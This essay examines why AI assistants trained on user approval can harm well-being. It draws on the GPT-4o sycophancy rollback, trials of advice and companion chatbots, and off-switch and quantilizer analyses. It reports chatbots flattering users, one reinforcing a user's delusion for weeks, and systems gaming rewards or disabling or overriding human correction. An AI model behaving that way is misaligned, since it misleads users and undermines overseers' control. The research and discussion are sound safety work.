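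Even a very large experiment on individual users would miss some effects of changing a platform's ranking for everyone. A platform-wide change would give journalists, politicians and video makers a reason to produce different things, and people would see the results whichever feed they used. Changing the feeds of a few thousand volunteers leaves those incentives as they were.

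## Approval ratings and well-being outcomes in chat assistants

ChatGPT users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, and OpenAI has used these clicks in training. A click records whether the user approved of the reply on reading it. That is nearly all a developer needs to know for some requests, such as one for a spreadsheet formula, which the user can try at once. But someone who asks whether to confront her sister rates the advice before she has followed it. Her rating can reflect whether the advice was clear, kind and close to what she hoped to hear, but not how the confrontation went, and her sister gives no rating.

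### The 2025 rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It changed the model's instructions late that Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

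The update scored well on OpenAI's test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests covered sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data that the company had just added to training. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a test of approval, so the good A/B result was weak evidence that users were better off.

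The episode doesn't prove that the clicks caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Rating single replies can also miss harm that builds up over a conversation. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had encouraged for nearly a month to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. When Brooks reported what had happened, OpenAI's support team encouraged him to give a thumbs-down to any reply that was "incorrect or otherwise problematic". By then he knew that the replies were wrong, but he would have had little reason to rate them down while he still believed them.

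### What affirmation does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorse what users have done or plan to do. On general requests for advice, human answers endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was on average 48 percentage points higher. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In one case, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top human answer explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up.

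Cheng and her co-authors then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized what they had done. In the third, they talked with an affirming or a critical model about a conflict from their own lives. The table gives the estimated effect of affirmation, in points on seven-point scales.

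| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Training on the quality ratings would favour the affirming reply in all three experiments. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

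The researchers assigned the replies at random, so these effects are causal. But because the experiments had no neutral group, part of each difference may come from the critical replies. People trusted the affirming model more and said they would return to it, but this evidence for "dependence" does not show that they did. The experiments also did not measure welfare. An apology may benefit the person who receives it more than the person who makes it, though repairing a relationship often helps both.

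### Trials that measured well-being

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a personal issue (health, career or relationships) or their hobbies. They measured well-being before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later. At the last survey, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said so.

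The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue scored 0.09 lower than those who had discussed hobbies. By the last survey the difference was −0.02, with an uncertainty range of −0.07 to 0.04. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true in the hobbies group. It is also only a correlation, since people ready to change their lives may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

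The trial is good evidence that one conversation about a problem does no more lasting good than one about hobbies. Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so it doesn't show whether talking to one has any effect. Testing that would have required a comparison group that talked to a friend or to nobody. Participants also had only one conversation, which is a modest test of advice about a career or a marriage.

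Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues tested longer exposure in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, by adding or subtracting a pattern of internal activity that affects how much it seeks a relationship with the user. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had its own experiences. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version and to either emotional topics or politics, for four weeks of short weekday conversations.

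People liked the relationship-seeking versions more and found them more engaging, but the advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points out of 100 in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. People also became sadder about conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Of all participants, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. Some people would show this pattern by chance, so the comparison between versions is more informative. The researchers estimate that one more person shows it for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

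After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had made no difference to emotional health, a score that combined depression, anxiety and general well-being (the estimate was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations). People felt slightly better just after talking to these versions, so a developer who measured mood at the end of each conversation would have found a benefit that didn't appear in the monthly questionnaires. Emotional conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. All these comparisons are causal. Kirk and colleagues also compared their participants with 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once, but that comparison isn't causal because they didn't assign people to the two studies at random.

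*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, describes a four-week randomized study in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers measured loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. The trial supports causal claims about what the researchers assigned, but not about how much people chose to talk, because loneliness may lead to heavy use as well as result from it.

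*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a 28-day trial in which people talked to ChatGPT daily about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would take personal issues to an AI or a human. According to the paper's full title, AI support shifts preferences even when people haven't chosen it.

An assistant can improve some aspects of well-being when its designers aim for that. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomized trial of Flourish, an app built to support mental health. Loneliness fell in both groups over a semester, but faster among people given the app. The app also seems to have raised positive feelings, but it had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or anger. The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, however little they used it, so unhappy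 users quitting can't explain the benefit.

### People who use AI companions

The largest claims of harm concern companion chatbots, but the evidence for those claims is weaker. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied users of Character.AI, which offers chatbots with personalities. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), people with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being.

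SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), a blog post about the study, gives more detail. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults, using six questions about matters such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging. Using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being (coefficient −0.48), more strongly among people who used them intensively or confided in them more. Light use for entertainment or productivity had no such association. These results are correlations from a survey, although the post describes them as harm. Unhappy people have more to confide, and people with fewer friends were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot in the first place.

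A study that follows people over time can help separate the effect of loneliness on chatbot use from the effect of chatbot use on loneliness. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes one that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. It suggests that loneliness leads people to chatbots and that using them for companionship may then make loneliness worse. This is better evidence than a single survey, but because the researchers didn't decide who used a chatbot, an event such as a divorce or a move could still have increased both loneliness and chatbot use.

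The Character.AI study also shows how much results depend on the measuring procedure. Only 12% of participants named companionship as their main reason for using the service, yet about half described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. Among the chat sessions that some participants donated, more than 80% centred on emotional or social support. SmarterArticles concludes that surveys greatly undercount companionship, but all three figures could be accurate because they measure different things. The survey required people to pick a single primary use, and someone who mainly wants entertainment can still look for comfort in many sessions. People who donated their conversations may also differ from those who didn't.

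### What automated and expert judges measure

Trials take months, and developers release new models more often than that, so researchers have found ways to score replies directly. The table compares four of these methods by who or what judges the replies and how the score relates to later well-being.

| Evaluation | Judge | What the score measures | Link to later well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement rate (Cheng and colleagues) | A language model | How often clear verdicts favour the user's action | Not measured, though affirmation changed people's intentions |
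| Comparison with Reddit advice (*When AI Gives Advice*) | Experts who read the advice | Which advice experts prefer | Not measured |
| Harmful-advice grader (Luettgau and colleagues) | A language model trained on professionals' ratings | Whether advice looks harmful | Almost all advice passed, but it did no more lasting good than talk about hobbies |
| Relationship-seeking score (Kirk and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | How far a reply resembles a companion's | No effect on well-being in four weeks, but more attachment |

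The endorsement rate leaves out every reply without an explicit verdict. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to general questions (29%) counted. A developer who used the rate as a target could lower it by training the model to avoid verdicts. That might not help users, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. A model could also get a perfect score by criticizing everyone. The rate is more useful for detecting a sudden change between versions, a check OpenAI lacked in April 2025.

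In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular Reddit answers, both overall and on effectiveness and warmth. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. Experts know more than most users about what tends to help, and they have less reason to enjoy flattery aimed at someone else. But they were predicting the advice's effects, and we can't tell from the ranking whether they were right.

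The harmful-advice grader agreed with professionals 96% of the time on whether a reply was safe or harmful, but that test left out the middle level of a five-level scale, where the hard cases are. On the full scale, it agreed only 70% of the time. It could still help screen out dangerous advice. In the trial, review found that 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and the safeguards blocked them. Passing this test is poor evidence of benefit, because nearly all messages passed and people still gained nothing lasting compared with a chat about hobbies.

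The relationship-seeking score has the closest connection to outcomes, because Kirk and colleagues varied the behaviour it measures and followed what happened to people. Other evaluations need the same test. Researchers could randomly assign people to several models with different scores and see whether those with the better-scoring models fare better.

### The case against judging by the next reply

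In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google argue that developers rely too much on what people prefer in the moment. Users notice an assistant's benefits at once, they say, but harm to skills, relationships, emotional resilience and independence may build up slowly. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first raised productivity and then gradually eroded expertise. If the specialists had rated each finished task, their ratings might have reflected only the productivity gain.

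The paper gathers other people's findings, some of them speculative, and doesn't test whether training for longer-term outcomes would prevent these losses. Its authors accept that training is only one cause.

Waiting longer before asking people the same question may not help much. After 20 sessions, participants in Kirk's trial still found the relationship-seeking versions 4 points more engaging, so a developer who waited a month for that rating would have made the same choice by a smaller margin. Asking about helpfulness made more difference, because participants rated the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful than the others, either at the start or later. But people can misjudge helpfulness too, and in Cheng's experiments they rated affirming replies higher in quality.

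### An opt-in mode for well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, propose that companies keep approval as the usual target but offer at least one mode trained for long-term well-being. Users would opt in to this mode and could decide whether the assistant should carry out requests, think a problem through with them, or challenge them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and users could overrule it.

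The paper gives the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous behaviour. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer once, but weeks of such answers can keep the person from facing the situation. It suggests three kinds of training signal that could detect this, each costing more than the last.

The cheapest proxy for well-being outcomes is a set of behavioural markers scored on each reply. A reply might score well if it helps the person tolerate uncertainty, encourages them to consider the other person's point of view, or offers sympathy without endorsing their interpretation. Psychologists have linked such behaviour to well-being, but researchers would still have to check that replies with these markers lead to better outcomes. Even valid markers can fail as optimization targets, because an assistant could learn to end every reply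 with "Have you thought about how she might feel?" and keep scoring well after users had started to ignore the question.

The second signal comes from a model that predicts the user's outcome partway through a conversation. Developers can use the predictions to reward each reply separately, before the outcome is known. In a method called potential-based shaping, the reward for a reply is the change it makes in the prediction. Suppose outcomes run from 0 to 1. The model predicts 0.5 at the start of a conversation, 0.7 after the first reply and 0.4 after the second, and the user later reports 0.6. The rewards for the two replies are 0.2 and −0.3, and the user's report adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The total is 0.1, the reported outcome minus the first prediction.

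The first prediction is made before the assistant writes anything, so the reply can't affect it, and the middle prediction cancels out. Errors in either one therefore can't change which way of replying gets the highest total reward. But this holds only when the follow-up is available. If developers substitute predictions for outcomes for the many users who never report back, the assistant is trained to raise the predictions themselves and can learn to exploit their errors, as it would with any reward model. Developers also still have to decide what the outcome should be.

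The third and most expensive signal comes from comparing whole conversations by how people feel about them afterwards, for example by ranking those that end in less regret higher. This requires following up with many people, because their outcomes also differ for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Suppose one way of replying raises well-being by 0.05 standard deviations more than another, and a developer compares one randomly assigned user of each. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the user who got the better replies will report the better outcome only 51.4% of the time. The developer would need about 10,000 such comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the replies instead changed regret about a particular decision by 0.5 standard deviations, about 100 comparisons would be enough.

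An assistant can reduce users' regret without improving their decisions. In Cheng's experiments, affirmation made people more certain that they had been in the right, which presumably reduces regret. A system trained to minimize regret might therefore learn to flatter users, which the new mode is supposed to prevent. Asking about several outcomes, including some that other people can check, would make this harder.

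### Objections to the proposal

One objection is that long-term outcomes are too noisy and too private to train on. Many people won't answer a follow-up, those who do may not be representative, and the company has to store sensitive answers, such as how someone's divorce turned out. Denton and colleagues add that an assistant is only one of many influences on a person's life. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already optimize for engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits. This is a fair criticism of current practice, but it doesn't show that noisy outcomes would make a better training signal. Their suggestion to use voluntary follow-ups for evaluation first is more convincing, because a company can compare two versions of an assistant using group averages from a few thousand volunteers.

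Others think approval should remain the usual target, because most people want an assistant that does what they ask without lecturing them. Anderson and colleagues agree for coding, summarizing and searching. But people bring every kind of request to the same assistant. Someone who asks for help wording an angry email to her sister may think of it as a writing task, and she would probably not switch to another mode first.

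A company could also leave training unchanged and instead give the model written instructions or remind users to take breaks. OpenAI says its emergency change to GPT-4o's instructions reduced much of the harm within days of the release, which suggests that this approach can help quickly. Anderson and colleagues expect such fixes to become less effective if training keeps rewarding approval. OpenAI later withdrew the model, which fits that expectation, but one episode is little evidence about what happens over years.

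The remaining objection is paternalism, since an assistant that challenges people for their own good needs some view of what their good is, and that view will come mostly from its developers. Letting users choose the mode partly answers this objection, because someone who asks for a coach has agreed to hear unwelcome things, as with a human coach. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. Requiring consent also limits whom the mode can help. Allan Brooks, who believed for weeks that he was saving the world, would have had no reason to turn on a setting that challenged him.

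## Alternatives to maximizing one measure

### Treating measures as evidence

Most AI systems optimize a fixed target. If that target is star ratings, a user who tries to switch the system off is only an obstacle to collecting more of them. In an assistance game, designers instead make the system's goal whatever is good for the user, and the system treats ratings, clicks and instructions as evidence of what that is.

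*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple case in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a person what it plans to do and let her decide. For example, an assistant that has drafted a blunt email from a user to her sister might estimate a 70% chance that sending it would be worth 10 to the user and a 30% chance that it would be worth −15.

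| What the assistant does | Value if sending is good (70%) | Value if sending is bad (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the email at once | 10 | −15 | 2.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows her the email and waits | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting is best because she will stop the email if it is a bad idea. In general, if U is the value of acting and the person always decides correctly, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

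Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0) },

which here is the smaller of 7 and 4.5. Both terms are positive whenever the system thinks the action could turn out either way. If it is certain, one of them is zero and it gains nothing by asking.

The result depends on the system treating her decision as information. A faulty connection that blocked emails at random would only lower the expected value of sending them. A system that regards the off switch as this kind of fault has a reason to disable it.

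People also make mistakes. If the user decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 11.5e, which is better than sending at once if e is below 39%. But if the assistant is 98% sure that sending is good, it will wait only for someone who errs less than 3% of the time. A completely certain system defers only to a person who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors think a system should sometimes refuse to defer, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool.

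This approach has a weakness, which is that the system's prior (its initial estimate) may be wrong. Suppose the assistant is 98% sure that sending a blunt email is good, because users usually give its blunt emails a thumbs-up before sending them, but only half of such emails turn out well. If the user errs 5% of the time, the assistant will send the email without asking. Even if it is forced to ask and she says no, it will calculate a 72% chance that sending is good and conclude that she is probably mistaken. The wrong prior does the same damage as a wrong target. More data won't necessarily correct the prior, because behaviour alone can't establish which of a person's choices are mistakes.

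Designers can respond by making the system less confident. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a system will defer to someone who reasons imperfectly only if it is uncertain, and raises the question of whether designers could choose priors that favour deferring. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a system more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance between a robot that won't defer and one too inefficient to help.

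Extra caution seems worthwhile for an assistant that occasionally does something important, such as sending an email. It is less practical for a feed, because users can't approve every post before seeing it. A viewer who is asked at midnight whether to play another video may also give an answer she later regrets.

### Optimizing less hard

Designers can also keep an imperfect measure as the target and limit how hard the system pursues it. In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed a system called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted way of behaving. It ranks the actions by the measure and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition, which implies that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely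 as it was under the base distribution. On average, the quantilizer therefore causes at most 1/q times as much harm as the base behaviour, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

*Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. In the earlier example, where one option in 10,000 had a gross error that put it at the top, searching a million options gave an average welfare of 0. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1% gets about 1.3, however many options it searches, because only one pick in a hundred is a gross error. Drawing from the top 0.1% gives about 1.5, but drawing from the top 0.01% gives 0 again, because that group contains only errors. The designer still has to choose q without knowing how common the errors are. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) takes such a threshold as given and leaves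 open how a system might adjust it as it learns.

Choosing the base distribution is another problem. A platform could use its current feed, but if that feed is already full of compulsive videos, the quantilizer's output will be too. The protection also weakens if the platform keeps updating the base. A platform that draws each month's feed from the top 10% of the previous month's will, after four months, be drawing from the top 0.01% of the original. A fixed base avoids this but will gradually go out of date.

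*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects that weaker optimization is too limiting, because it restricts everything the system plans and does. The objection is strong for tasks such as writing code that has to pass a test, where the user often needs hard optimization. It is weaker for welfare, because much of the apparent gain from optimizing harder may be error in the measure. Developers could apply the restriction only to tasks whose results they can't check.

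The same paper describes limiting how far ahead a system plans. Training ignores any outcome beyond a fixed horizon, so the system has no incentive to set up a later reward. The paper cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this method, combined with approval feedback, prevented language-model agents from gaming their rewards over several steps. As in Bob's case, a short horizon still leaves an incentive for bad behavior that is rewarded immediately, such as flattery, so the person giving approval would have to look further ahead than the system does.

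### Setting floors

A designer can use constraints to have the system maximize one measure, such as viewing time, while keeping others, such as sleep, above a minimum. The designer then doesn't need to decide how much extra viewing makes up for lost sleep, because no amount of viewing makes up for sleep below the minimum.

In the earlier example of a content feed, maximizing only revenue and engagement gave a total value of 14.1 out of a possible 20. If the designer also sets a floor of 4 for both content diversity and community well-being, revenue and engagement reach about 5.8 each and the total is 19.7. If the designer sets a floor for diversity but forgets community well-being, diversity stays at 4, community well-being falls to 0, and the total is 17. The theorem on omitted attributes still applies to any that have no floor.

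Platforms can also game floors. One that measures sleep by survey could meet its floor by asking people after a quiet weekend. But the incentive to do this ends once the score reaches the floor, whereas under maximization it continues. Designers could also remove maximization altogether. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes systems that aim to meet set goals on several criteria on average. In the feed example, a system that aimed for 5 on each attribute would reach the best total and have no reason to go further. However, someone would have to know that 5 was the right level and have a usable measure of all four attributes.

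### Keeping a measure out of training

OpenAI tested its sycophantic update partly with the same kind of clicks it had used in training. A company can avoid this by reserving some measures for monitoring. For example, if it never trains on the regret users report a month later, the system has no chance to learn to exploit errors in that measure, so a rise in regret is a useful warning.

Staff can still exploit those errors unintentionally, because choosing which versions to release is also optimization. The drift formula for best-of-n sampling, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives a rough idea of how much. Choosing the best of 20 versions by the monitoring measure gives 2.0, far less than the 12.8 for choosing the best of a million answers. But companies make many such choices. If staff choose the better of two versions 150 times a year, and the choices are independent, the total is 29.

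Using a measure only as a veto reduces the optimization pressure on it. If a company rejects a model version only when it scores in the worst 5%, 150 such decisions apply less than 8 nats of pressure in total. But the company doesn't learn which of the remaining versions is best, and it still needs another target for training.

### The case against preference as the target

All these methods leave open what the system should aim at. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences, even if it could measure them perfectly. They give three main reasons.

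A preference ranks one option above another without recording the values behind the ranking. One person may prefer a frank reply because it is honest, and another may prefer the same reply because it is short. Their choices are identical, but they might disagree if the options were a long honest reply and a short evasive one. Philosophers call concepts such as honesty, health and beauty "thick" because they both describe something and evaluate it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people judge options by several such concepts, weigh those judgements against each other where they can, and only then form a preference. A system that learns only the final ranking can't reliably predict what someone would want in a new situation.

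Secondly, people can't always weigh their values against each other. The paper's example is someone choosing between a democratic country where she is likely to be poor and a secure life in a country without political freedom. She may think neither option is better, but they needn't be equally good. If they were, an extra £100 a year would make the first country the better option, and it probably wouldn't be enough to do that. No single score can represent her view, because if two options have equal scores, any improvement to one gives it the higher score. A system that scores every option will rank the two countries anyway, and may steer her towards one before she has made up her mind.

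Defenders of utility theory reply that such gaps leave people open to exploitation. Suppose she has the first country with the extra £100. She might swap it for the second country, since she prefers neither, and then swap that for the first country without the £100. She has lost £100 through trades that each seemed acceptable. Following recent work by Elliott Thornley and others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap. This seems to answer the objection, so a rational agent doesn't need a complete ranking.

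The third reason is that expected utility theory has no standard for which preferences are acceptable. It requires people to have consistent preferences and to act on them effectively, but the addict in Parfit's example can do both, and so can someone who wants to hurt a colleague out of anger. When a person's preferences change, the theory also gives no reason to favour the old ones or the new ones.

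Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single preference score works well enough for bounded tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know how to trade cost against quality. But when one system adds up scores across everything a person does, it has an incentive to steer the person towards requests that are easy to satisfy.

### Standards for a role

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that, instead of targeting preferences, an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, just as people expect different things of a teacher and a judge. On this view, a good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants. It helps people think through hard choices without pretending that one option is best, lets their values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others on their behalf. The paper also argues that everyone with a stake in a system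 should help negotiate its standards.

One advantage is that people who disagree about the good life may still agree about what a good tutor does. If they can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using standards people would accept under fair conditions, or letting each group run its own system where this does little harm to others. They expect agreement on standards to be easier than agreement on one scale for everybody's preferences. This is plausible, but companies now mostly write the standards themselves. Deciding which standards people would accept also depends on who imagines the negotiation.

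Training a system to meet such standards still requires measurement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that labellers in RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it, so their labels are evidence about a standard. But the developer still has to write instructions for the labellers, fit a reward model to their judgements and train the assistant to score well on that model. An assistant can learn to look respectful of people's autonomy just as it can learn to look helpful. The standards therefore need operational definitions, but only provisional ones that developers can correct, like those Feest defends in psychology.

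Standards of conduct can be easier to check than welfare, because a reader can often tell from a transcript whether an assistant admitted a mistake but not whether the user was better off a month later. Some standards, such as not lying, can also be met completely, whereas an assistant can always try to make someone a little more satisfied. But good conduct may not lead to good outcomes, and finding out whether people do better with an assistant that meets the standard still requires a measure of welfare.

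### Well-being in developers' written principles

AI companies already publish standards of this kind. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its assistant Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. It lists well-being as one of five things Claude should consider when helping someone, along with immediate desires, deeper goals, unstated expectations and autonomy. Claude is meant to give "appropriate weight" to users' long-term flourishing, but the document assigns no number to that weight.

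The document relies on comparisons and examples instead. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and reliance on it is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be happy not to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve. To avoid imposing one idea of the good life, the document draws on what people have long recognized about being good for someone, for example that flattery and isolation do damage and that moralizing is disrespectful. This resembles the rough knowledge that Daniell used to criticize Wedgwood's thermometer. Such knowledge is most reliable in clear cases, and people may disagree about what a particular user would endorse on reflection.

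OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives well-being a smaller role. The assistant may push back when a request goes against the user's best interests, but it must respect the user's final decision. Without evidence to the contrary, it should assume that users have a weak preference for things such as truth, kindness and human flourishing. It must not pursue revenue for OpenAI. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the assistant should say that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the company intends to optimize responses for users' benefit, not for "non-beneficial time-on-site". Applying this standard requires a way to tell beneficial time from non-beneficial time, which is the problem YouTube faced with watch time.

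Written principles can use thick concepts that a score would lose, and they let outsiders argue with the developer's choices. OpenAI says a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake. The main objection is that principles this vague may not constrain anyone, since a company could describe almost any popular product as good for its users. Precise rules would be easier to enforce, but Askell and her co-authors worry that a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping. They accept that relying on judgement makes behaviour harder to predict and evaluate.

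### How developers judge compliance

A company still uses a score when it checks whether its models follow the text. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test, which has 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Model Spec. Each conversation comes with a brief rubric of what counts as compliance. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Model Spec, the rubric and the reply, and rates compliance from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply passes if the median is 6 or 7. The researchers checked the rubrics by comparing rubric-based verdicts on sample replies with people's verdicts.

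GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The improvement since GPT-4o is much too large to be chance, though part of it may reflect changes to the Model Spec after GPT-4o was trained. With only 596 conversations, the 2-point gap between the two newer models could easily be chance. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, also did the grading, and it may favour replies based on its own reading of the rules.

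Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the test doesn't weight situations by how important or common they are. It has fewer than three conversations per point, mostly simple, everyday ones. A test like this could miss the kind of harm Allan Brooks suffered over weeks of conversation. The test measures whether replies follow the Model Spec, so a model could pass every time without making anyone's life better.

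Training can also override a written principle. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when OpenAI released its April 2025 update. OpenAI had trained on a signal that worked against that principle. It now lists such accidents among the reasons its models fall short of the Model Spec, and says it treats them as serious bugs.

*SpecEval* concludes that outsiders should test models before problems appear. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Alan Chan of the research organization GovAI asks developers to explain how they make models follow their published principles and to report how well they succeed. Outside testers could also keep their conversations and rubrics private so that developers couldn't train on them. Testers could follow volunteers for several months to see whether the models that comply best are also the ones that leave people better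 off.
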